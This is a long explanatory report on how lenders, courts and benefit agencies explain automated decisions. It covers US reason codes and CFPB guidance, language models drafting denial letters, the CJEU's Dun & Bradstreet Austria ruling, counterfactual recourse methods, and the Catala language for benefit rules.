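FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, worked with researchers at Stanford to test whether commercial tools handle these problems well. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), seven technology companies applied their tools to the same credit models. The team also tested open-source tools, including SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant. The credit models ranged from a logistic regression, close to a traditional scorecard, to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The team trained them on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

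Nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal, so the team tested for two results they would expect if a tool had found them. Other applicants with similar values on the named features should usually be refused too. Improving the named features should also lower the predicted risk of default more than improving features chosen at random or features closely correlated with the named ones.

Some tools passed reliably, while others did no better than the correlated features or even the random ones. The gap between good and bad tools grew with the complexity of the model. A lender with a bad tool would send letters that look like every other lender's, and it couldn't learn which tools to avoid from the published results, because they omit the companies' names.

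The good tools largely agreed, though less so on complex models. Most of that disagreement disappeared once the researchers grouped related inputs. A traditional model might have a single input for late mortgage payments, whereas a machine-learning model may have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools can pick different ones. This is a reason to group related inputs, as the Wells Fargo method does. Without grouping, a blame of 3 split evenly over three inputs would give each a blame of 1, and all three would rank below a single input with 1.5.

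These results show that some tools beat a random choice, but not that the tools found the most important features. Nobody could test how well the tools' output translates into the phrases that applicants read in their letters, because the company that supplied the data had masked the descriptions of the features.

### From features to sentences

Lenders usually translate a model's features into reasons using reason codes, which are stock phrases that each cover one or more features. For example, the model may have scored the number of card accounts above three quarters of their limits, and the lender writes "credit use" in the letter. Many lenders take their phrases from the sample forms in the regulation or use categories just as broad. According to Blattner and colleagues, lenders do this to reduce legal uncertainty and avoid revealing how they assess applicants, and the broad phrases may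 also be easier to understand.

A language model could instead write a paragraph for each applicant. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested this with five language models. They trained a scoring model on 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany and took 100 of the applicants it would refuse. For each one, they gave the language models the applicant's details, the averages for accepted applicants and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and asked for an explanation. They then checked how often the explanations correctly stated each feature's value, its direction (for or against the applicant) and its rank.

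| Language model | Values correct | Direction correct | Ranking correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Most of the errors in direction were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods. For instance, a credit history labelled "critical" and the lack of a current account both sound bad, but they counted in an applicant's favour under this scoring model. GPT-4o mini never described such values correctly, while the two best models did so 80 to 94 per cent of the time. Across all four datasets in the study, which also covered employment and education, 86 per cent of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal.

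This is the opposite of what the ECOA requires, because the applicant would read a fluent, specific reason for the denial that had actually helped her. The error is partly due to the prompt, which included the three largest SHAP values whether they counted for or against the applicant. A lender that included only the values that counted against her would remove most of the opportunities for this error, and a list of principal reasons doesn't need the others.

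GPT-4o mini was also less accurate for women, naming the correct leading factor for 65 per cent of them and 90 per cent of men. It tended to put the state of the current account first whatever the SHAP values were, and this was less often the true leading factor for women. Hiding the applicant's sex from the language model does not reliably prevent such errors, because they come from the other details in the file. The two most accurate models showed no significant difference between men and women, but they were also the most expensive, which matters to a lender that sends thousands of letters.

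*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes training a language model on US mortgage records to explain approvals and refusals. The version that consumers read gets an extra round of training that rewards readability and politeness, each with its own score, while the part of the model trained in the earlier round stays fixed. Neither score measures whether the letter names the right factor, so a lender would need to test the final wording as well as the earlier stage.

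### The two circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which set out its reading of the law. In the first, Circular 2022-03 of May 2022, the bureau held that lenders have the same duty to give reasons whether they use machine learning or conventional methods. A lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Blattner and colleagues note that the bureau also reminded lenders to validate any explanation method that only approximates the model, but did not say how.

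The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), addressed whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms even when those reasons don't accurately or specifically identify the ones behind a refusal. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) summarized the answer as "in many circumstances, no". DS News reported that the bureau was concerned that lenders now feed their models large amounts of data, some of it harvested by tracking consumers, and may refuse people for reasons they would not think relevant to their finances. For example, if a model marks an applicant down for changing her phone number three times in a year and the lender ticks "length of residence" as the nearest box, the letter gives her a specific but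 false reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to its own list. But the circulars had only interpreted the law. The act, section 1002.9 and the official commentary are still in force, including the words about factors "actually considered or scored". In April 2026 the bureau changed Regulation B itself. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that rule removed the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It kept the ban on treating applicants worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the notice requirements, which mainly support that ban.

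As of December 2026, lenders therefore have the same duty as before, but less official guidance on how it applies to complex models. The bureau has withdrawn its statement that complexity is no excuse, but the remaining text contains no exception for complex models.

### How specific is specific enough?

In *CFPB Guidance Puts Creditors on Notice About AI-Involved Adverse Actions* (2023), the law firm Jones Day read the second circular as pushing lenders to connect each denial to the applicant's actual circumstances. Some critics thought this went further than the law allowed, as the title of Law360's *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* shows.

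The regulation's text gives that objection some support. Under Appendix C of Regulation B, "proper use" of the sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons, so a lender that ticks a box on the government's own form can reasonably expect to have met that duty. The appendix also repeats that the lender need not explain how or why a factor mattered, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for detail about each applicant's circumstances.

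But the form protects lenders only if they use it properly, and ticking a reason that did not lead to the refusal can hardly be proper when the commentary requires the actual one. The permission to leave out "how or why" lets a lender write "length of residence" without "too short", but only if the model scored length of residence. This seems the better reading, and it doesn't depend on the circulars. Lenders can still use the checklist whenever one of its reasons is true and specific. It remains unclear how broad a true reason may be, for example whether "credit history" is specific enough when the model scored one late mortgage payment.

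Lenders also worry that precise reasons would reveal their models to competitors or help applicants game the models. The regulation partly addresses this concern because it doesn't require letters to include weights, thresholds or formulas. A few factor names reveal little about a model with hundreds of inputs, although a competitor who collected thousands of letters might learn more.

The stronger argument for broad phrases is that they help the reader. "Late mortgage payments" is easier to understand than three separate counts of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and FinRegLab's results suggest it is also more reliable. But it doesn't tell an applicant whose file contains a mistake which entry to check. Appendix C lets lenders design their own forms, so a lender could meet both needs by printing the broad reason and, underneath, the entry that counted most against the applicant: "Late mortgage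 payments. Our records show one payment more than 60 days late, in March 2025."

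## The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment: explaining what would have changed the outcome

Unlike US lenders, lenders in the EU have no general duty to give the principal reasons in every refusal letter. People who want to know why an automated system turned them down rely mainly on their right to ask under the GDPR. Lawyers disagreed about how much explanation people could demand until 27 February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in case C-203/22, a dispute over a phone contract at €10 a month.

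### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit scoring company, had found her not creditworthy enough. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

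According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK had only a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the company sent her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the company had met its obligations.

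CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was much longer than what she had received:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in an age band alike

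The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this, so the company would have to provide a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

There was good reason to check the information CK had received, because it seemed to be false. The score the company had shown her indicated very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she was unfit to pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of that score would not have explained the refusal.

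### What the court required

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person get a human involved, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

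In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. The CJEU has now found such a right in Article 15(1)(h), because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The phrase "actually applied" rules out a plausible account of some other procedure, though the court did not use the word "faithful". Under the judgment, CK can also use her right of access to obtain the credit profile that the operator relied on, and the company has to explain why that profile conflicts with the result of the "equal weighting".

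The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so the company could not comply by simply sending CK its algorithm. The complexity of a system does not excuse a deployer from explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them, though press releases do not bind the court.

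The court found a separate right to check the underlying data in the opening words of Article 15(1). This right gives people access to any personal data the deployer holds about them, so they could find a mistyped figure even if the explanation of the decision leaves it out.

The court rejected the company's main argument on trade secrets. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

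This procedure also affects who can verify the explanation. The expert had wanted CK to receive other people's scores, but the CJEU didn't say that she must. A regulator or judge may therefore be the only outsider who can compare the explanation with what the system did. The CJEU only interprets EU law for national courts, so it left the outcome of CK's case to the Vienna court.

The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if the company told CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. This is known as a counterfactual explanation.

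### Finding the nearest record that passes

Suppose a lender calculates a score by halving an applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros and subtracting 2 for each missed payment. The pass mark is 12. An applicant with an income of €28,000 and three missed payments scores 14 − 6 = 8, so the lender refuses her. She would have passed with an income of €36,000 (18 − 6 = 12) or with only one missed payment (14 − 2 = 12).

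We can find these answers by hand because the model has two inputs. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues proposed a search for the record that is closest to the applicant's own and gets the desired score:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x_i,x')$$

- $x_i$ is the applicant's real record, here an income of 28 and three missed payments.
- $x'$ is the altered record that the software is looking for. "Arg min" means the $x'$ that makes the whole expression as small as possible.
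- $f_w(x')$ is the score that the model gives to the altered record. The model's weights $w$, here 0.5 and −2, stay fixed.
- $y'$ is the desired score, 12. The squared difference measures how far the altered record misses it. For the unaltered record, this is (8 − 12)² = 16.
- $d(x_i,x')$ is the distance between the two records.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much a missed target counts compared with distance. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the altered record scores close enough to the target.

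An income and a number of missed payments have no common unit, so the distance needs a scale for each feature $k$:

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To compute it for income, we take the median income in the data, find how far each person's income is from it, and take the median of those distances. A large change in a feature therefore counts as small if people differ widely on that feature.

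Let the MAD be €8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising the applicant's income by €8,000 is then a distance of 1, while removing two missed payments is a distance of 2, so the search changes only her income. How far it gets depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Income in the altered record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €33,500 | 10.75 |
| 1 | €35,750 | 11.88 |
| 10 | €35,975 | 11.99 |

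The search approaches 12 but doesn't reach it, so a lender that copied the last row into a letter would recommend an income too low to pass. The lender has to check the final figure against the pass mark and round up.

Another lender with the same model but different customers could get a different answer. If its MAD were €4,000 for income and 2 for missed payments, the distances would be 2 and 1, and the search would change the missed payments instead. The method also fails if more than half the customers have never missed a payment, which is quite likely. The MAD for missed payments is then zero, and the software would have to divide by zero.

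Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to the dataset's two categories, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6, although US averages normally run from 0 to 4. Squared distances tend to spread a change over all the features, and without a scale for each feature, the distance didn't account for how little grade averages vary. With the MAD distance, the search changed the exam scores and left the grade averages as they were.

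It also changed the race of the two black students to white, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. But the same network produced explanations for the other three students that didn't mention race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual without a protected characteristic doesn't show that the characteristic was irrelevant.

A single counterfactual would probably not satisfy the CJEU either. If the lender told the applicant only that an income of €36,000 would have been enough, she would not know that it had also used her missed payments, and the judgment entitles her to understand which of her data the lender used. For this two-factor model, a fuller letter would still be short:

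> We used two facts about you: a yearly income of €28,000 and three missed payments. From these we calculated a score of 8, and you needed 12 to pass. If either fact is wrong, you can tell us and we will correct it. You would have passed if your income had been €36,000 or if you had missed only one payment, with the other fact unchanged.

With hundreds of inputs, the lender would have to group them or leave some out, and the judgment gives no guidance on how.

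### Changes that a person can make

The applicant can look for a better-paid job, but she can't undo payments she has already missed. Nothing in the formula above distinguishes the two. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to changes that the person could make:

$$\min_a\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

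Here $a$ is a set of changes to the applicant's record $x$, and $f(x+a)=+1$ means that the model approves the changed record. $A(x)$ contains only changes the applicant can make. For example, she can't change her age, and she can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The cost of a change measures how hard it is, for instance by how many places she would have to move up the population's income ranking. In the worked example, $A(x)$ excludes any reduction in missed payments, so the answer is to raise her income by €8,000.

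The method works for linear models, which add up weighted features as this lender's does. Its main advantage is that it can prove no solution exists. If nobody in the applicant's line of work earns more than €35,000, her best possible score is 17.5 − 6 = 11.5, and the model offers her no recourse. This proof depends on the income limit. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits so that the software doesn't rule out recourse too easily, but the recourse it finds may then be unrealistic, such as requiring someone's income to rise from $50,000 to $1 million.

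A lender can guarantee everyone recourse by using a linear model in which people can change every feature, provided that the model doesn't refuse everyone. Ustun and colleagues note that leaving out features people can't change may make predictions less accurate and easier to manipulate.

But the restriction also removes information that an applicant may need to find errors in her data. Although she can't undo a missed payment, she can correct a false record of one. If the bank recorded two of her three missed payments by mistake, it should have approved the loan, and only the counterfactual about missed payments would draw her attention to the error. A deployer that limits its explanations to changes she can make should therefore still show her the data on file.

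Barocas and colleagues also worry that if a decision depended mostly on characteristics outside a person's control, a list of easy changes may convince her that she was refused for something she could have avoided. In the example, the missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 6 points, and a letter that mentioned only income would leave this out.

### Acting on the advice

Even a change that looks possible may not correspond to any single action. Barocas and colleagues point out that people can raise their income by changing jobs, working more hours or waiting for a raise, and that these actions affect other features differently. Someone who waits for a raise also spends longer in her present job. If that improves her score, she may need a smaller raise than the one in the counterfactual.

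They also object that the advice can conflict with the rest of her life. She may be thinking of moving to a job with better health insurance, and following a letter's advice to stay longer in her present job would mean giving that up for a loan. The lender doesn't know about these plans, and Barocas and colleagues don't want it to collect the information, because a lender that knew about everyone's health and family would be a privacy disaster.

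They also doubt that models behave as simply as the advice suggests. An applicant may approach the target gradually or overshoot it, which is harmless only if more of the change is always better. But a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. It may also set the interest rate, in which case advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan is little help in getting a cheap one. And lenders regularly retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues would treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a person who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed in the meantime. This would make the advice reliable, but the lender would bear the risk of honouring an outdated model.

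Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that ignoring cause and effect can lead to bad advice even when the model is simple and never changes. In their example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. According to a standard counterfactual, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

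Suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to her balance, which brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. She needs a raise of $10,000, but the counterfactual gave a figure of $25,000 because it kept her savings fixed while her salary rose.

Following a counterfactual can also fail to produce the desired result. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude for a better yield. The air is cooler there, and the change in temperature may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is certain to work only if the features that the person changes don't affect any others. They propose instead that the software use a causal model to predict how each possible action would change the person's whole record,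 and recommend the easiest action that leads to approval.

The calculation for an individual needs a causal model with exact equations for how each feature affects the others, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences several of them at once. A bank doesn't have such a model for its customers. Wachter and colleagues had already defended leaving causes out, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. This defence works well for mistakes, since a clerk who mistypes a salary doesn't change the bank balance, but it doesn't work for advice about what to do next. A lender without a causal model can still truthfully say that the applicant would have passed with a salary of $100,000, but it shouldn't present that figure as what she needs to earn.

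### Reasons that offer no recourse

Many lenders give applicants a list of important factors instead of a counterfactual. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often such a list would help someone get approved. They trained credit models on three public datasets and, for each refused applicant, took the four factors SHAP or LIME ranked highest. For each factor, they checked whether any change the applicant could make to it would lead the model to approve them.

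Their measure is the responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\hat y^{\text{target}}\mid a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

$A_j(x)$ contains the changes the applicant could make to feature $j$, including any unavoidable effects on other features, and $\hat y^{\text{target}}$ is approval. Suppose the applicant with three missed payments could change her income from 28 to any other whole number of thousands from 20 to 60. Of these 40 values, the 25 from 36 upwards would get her the loan, so income scores 0.625. Her number of missed payments can only increase, so it scores 0.

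The results for logistic regression, the simplest of the three types of model tested, were poor. All figures are percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset | One change is enough | Only several changes together are enough | No recourse | SHAP list has no factor that helps alone | LIME list has no factor that helps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (5,842 people) | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
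| German loans (1,000 people) | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Give Me Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 65.5 |

The last two columns combine two problems: some refused applicants had no single change that would help, and others had one that their list left out. In the home equity data, 59 per cent had no such change. SHAP's list included a helpful factor for 22.7 per cent of all refused applicants, or about 55 per cent of the 41 per cent whom a single change could have helped. LIME's did so for 7.3 per cent, or about 18 per cent of that group. In the German data, nearly three quarters of refused applicants were one change away from approval, but SHAP's lists didn't include a useful factor for any of them.

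Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, raised the share of SHAP lists with at least one useful factor from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent in the home equity data, from 53.2 to 66.9 per cent in the Give Me Credit data, and from zero to 34.9 per cent in the German data. The other lists now named only features that people can change in principle, but changing any one of them would not have got the applicant approved.

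Even a useful factor can mislead an applicant if the explanation doesn't say which way it must change and to what value. Cheon and colleagues retrained a more complex model on the Give Me Credit data without first grouping the numbers into coarse bands. One applicant was using 99 per cent of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66 or 50 per cent, but not at 55. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would have led to approval was a fall of at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, that lower income is better. Cheon and colleagues' model was experimental, not a lender's product, but it shows that ordinary training can produce such a rule if nobody prevents it.

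These figures show that a lender can't assume a faithful list of reasons is also useful advice. A feature can be the main reason for a refusal and still be impossible to change, and the US rules would require the lender to name it, so the figures don't show that SHAP and LIME misidentify the reasons. The figures probably overstate how much recourse exists, because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone and counted a change as available even if it would be very hard for a particular person.

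Their lists contain only factors that would each lead to approval if changed alone, which solves the problem of misleading advice. For people without recourse, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators instead. That can't be right as a general rule, because a person the model will refuse whatever she does may have the strongest case for contesting the decision, especially if the cause is her age. Her right to an explanation under the CJEU's judgment also doesn't depend on whether she can change the result. It would be better to give her the reasons and tell her plainly that nothing she can do would change this model's decision.

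### Related EU rules in December 2026

The phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score. In such cases the operator may be unable to explain the score, while the scoring company can object that it didn't decide anything. The CJEU had closed this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The agency then owes the explanation. It is unclear how much weight a business can give to other information before it stops "drawing strongly" on the score. The CJEU had paused CK's case until this ruling, and the Vienna court kept its questions because *SCHUFA* had not answered them.

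Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers seeking loans a broader right. A person can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask for a human review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her the loan, it must tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment.

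Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a lender might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The consumer would still have their right under the directive. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because it doesn't treat an ordinary contract for a continuing service, paid for monthly, as credit.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides another right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the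 decision. The right also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere, so it mainly fills gaps left by laws such as the GDPR.

It is harder to say when people can use Article 86, but on the Act's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 113* as first adopted, the EU's AI Act generally applied from that date, with some exceptions. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amended Article 113 doesn't postpone. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise concludes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the change as moving the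 obligations for high-risk systems, which could suggest to readers that Article 86 moved too.

Article 86 may not have any practical effect yet. The rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that it has no "high-risk system" to explain until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

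The other difficulty is the amended Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption refers to the whole act, so a literal reading would free a lender with an older scoring system from Article 86 even after December 2027. The recital on this provision is mainly about providers who want to keep selling existing systems, which supports a narrower reading. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would be safer relying on the consumer credit rules and the GDPR.

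## Reasons that name the rule: benefit calculations and removed posts

A benefit agency has to use the formula set by law, whereas a lender can choose its own scoring formula. The agency can therefore explain a result by naming the legal rule behind each step, and well-designed software can record those rules as it runs. Online platforms in the EU also have to name a rule when they remove a post, but their reasons tend to be much less useful because many platforms don't show how the post broke the rule.

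### Law written as a program

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how French agencies usually turn law into software. Lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers write code from it, often without looking at the statute. Staff at one administration told the researchers that the specification is often ambiguous, so programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. In the resulting code, it can be hard to tell which article of the law a line implements.

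The three researchers designed a programming language, Catala, so that each file contains the text of the law, with the code for each passage right after it. A lawyer and a programmer can write and check the code together, one passage at a time. Catala's *Tutorial* builds up such a file from a fictional tax code.

Statutes are awkward to program because they usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later. Under Section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell a home pay no tax on the profit if they owned it and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps the tax-free profit at $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples and cancel the exemption for anyone who has used it in the past two years. In Catala, programmers write the general rule where it appears in the law and mark later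 passages as exceptions. The program uses the general rule only when no exception applies. If two exceptions apply and nobody has specified which takes priority, the program reports an error.

When programmers run a test case, Catala lists every definition it used and where each one appears in the code and the statute. Merigoux and colleagues built this log for debugging and suggested extending it into explanations for citizens. CatalaLang's *catala-explain* is a module for building explanations from these logs, but its developers last changed the code in January 2024. The French tax authority (DGFiP) also has an income tax project in Catala, *IR Catala*, which labels the legal interpretations that the authority has validated.

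### From the facts to the letter

Merigoux and colleagues wrote the entire French family benefits calculation in Catala. It covers 27 articles of the Social Security Code in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. The program counts the dependent children, sets a base amount that depends partly on household income, adjusts it for children who live in two homes, and applies special rules to borderline cases, such as an income just above a threshold. The invented benefit below has the same four steps but much simpler rules:

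- **Article 1.** A child counts if under 20 and earning no more than €1,000 a month.
- **Article 2.** The benefit is €80 a month for each child who counts.
- **Article 3.** As an exception to Article 2, the rate is €40 if the household's income is above €70,000 a year.
- **Article 4.** A child who lives half the time with another parent counts as half a child.
- **Article 5.** Article 3 can't cost a household more in a year than the amount by which its income exceeds €70,000.

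A father claims for three children. The eldest is 19 and earns €1,200 a month, the second is 14, and the youngest is 8 and spends half her time with her mother. The household's income is €70,600 a year. The record of the run would look like this:

| Step | Facts used | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the children | Ages 19, 14 and 8; the eldest earns €1,200 a month | Article 1 | The two younger children count |
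| Set the rate | Income of €70,600 | Article 3, exception to Article 2 | €40 per child |
| Adjust for shared care | The youngest lives half the time with her mother | Article 4 | 1.5 × €40 = €60 |
| Check for a borderline income | Income is €600 over the limit | Article 5 | €120 − €50 = €70 |

At the full rate, the father would get 1.5 × €80 = €120 a month. Article 3 would cut that by €60 a month, or €720 a year, although his income is only €600 over the limit. Article 5 therefore limits the loss to €600 a year, or €50 a month.

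The agency can turn each row into a sentence:

> Your family benefit is €70 a month. Your eldest child does not count because she earns €1,200 a month and the limit is €1,000 (Article 1). Your youngest counts as half because she lives with her mother half the time (Article 4). At the full rate, you would get €120 a month (Article 2). Your household income of €70,600 is €600 over the limit for the full rate (Article 3), so we have taken off €600 a year, or €50 a month (Article 5). If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us.

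This letter doesn't require a language model. For each article, a programmer can write one sentence with blanks, and the software fills in the values and prints the sentence only if that article affected the result. The sentence should also take the €1,000 limit from the program, so that the limit it states can't go out of date in the way Swartout warned about.

The father may instead want to know why his benefit fell. Suppose he got €200 a month last year, when his eldest had no job and his income was below €70,000, and he now gets €130 less. The record of this year's calculation isn't enough to explain the drop, so the agency has to rerun the program with one fact changed at a time. This is quick, since the Catala program for French family benefits takes about 150 milliseconds to run. The reruns show that his daughter's job accounts for €80 of the drop and his income for €50.

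The split isn't always this clear. Had his income risen to €90,000, Article 5 would not have helped him and his benefit would have fallen to €60. His daughter's job would account for €80 of the drop if we change her earnings first, but only €40 if we change the income first. Shapley values address the same problem of shared effects in credit models, and the problem arises here even though anyone can read every rule.

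### What the record can't explain

The record is a faithful explanation of what the program did, because the program produced it while calculating the result. But the record can't show that the program follows the law.

Merigoux and colleagues found such an error in the software behind the French government's benefits simulator. Under article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, the income cap on family benefits doesn't apply to families with one child in overseas territories. The simulator's code left this exception out, and its developers fixed it after the researchers reported it. Until then, the record of a calculation for one of these families could have cited a real article for the income cap and shown correct arithmetic. To notice the error, the family would have had to know about an exception that the record didn't mention.

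Keeping the statute next to the code makes such errors easier to find, but readers can still miss them. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students the code for part of Section 121, with a "less than or equal to" sign deliberately reversed. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of the seven spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging because the students had no programming experience and were reading foreign tax law. A claimant with a letter has much less information than the students had.

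Some translation choices aren't clearly errors. Catala stores the length of a period as a number of days, so a programmer must decide whether the "2 years" in Section 121 means 730 days or 731. *Rules, Computation and Politics* studied choices like this in French housing benefits. Its researchers had no access to the official source code, so they rebuilt the calculation themselves and interviewed the ministry staff who write the housing rules. They found that developers make three kinds of small choice without anyone noticing, which the paper calls imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. A record would present the result of such a choice as a requirement of the law unless the developers had documented the choice.

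Open-textured terms, which require judgment to apply to a particular case, cause a different problem. For example, the Catala program for Section 121 takes as input the periods when a house was someone's principal residence, and adds them up. If a taxpayer spent half of each week in a second house, somebody has to decide before the program runs which house was the principal residence. The record can then show that the periods add up to more than two years, but not why they count. The person who made that decision has to record their reasons separately.

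The program also doesn't check its data. If the daughter's €1,200 was her pay for two months, she earns €600 a month and should count. But the letter includes the figure, so the father has a good chance of noticing the error.

### Adding a language model

A language model could read the payslips and tenancy agreements that a rule engine can't. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the model proposes facts, each with a word-for-word quote from a document. The software checks that the quote is in the document, and a rule accepts the fact only if that kind of document can establish it. This would catch a model that invented the daughter's salary. But *Hybrid AI Patterns* notes that a fluent misreading looks like a correct one. If the model quoted "Total paid: €1,200" and overlooked the two-month pay period, the software wouldn't catch the mistake, because the quote would be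 genuine.

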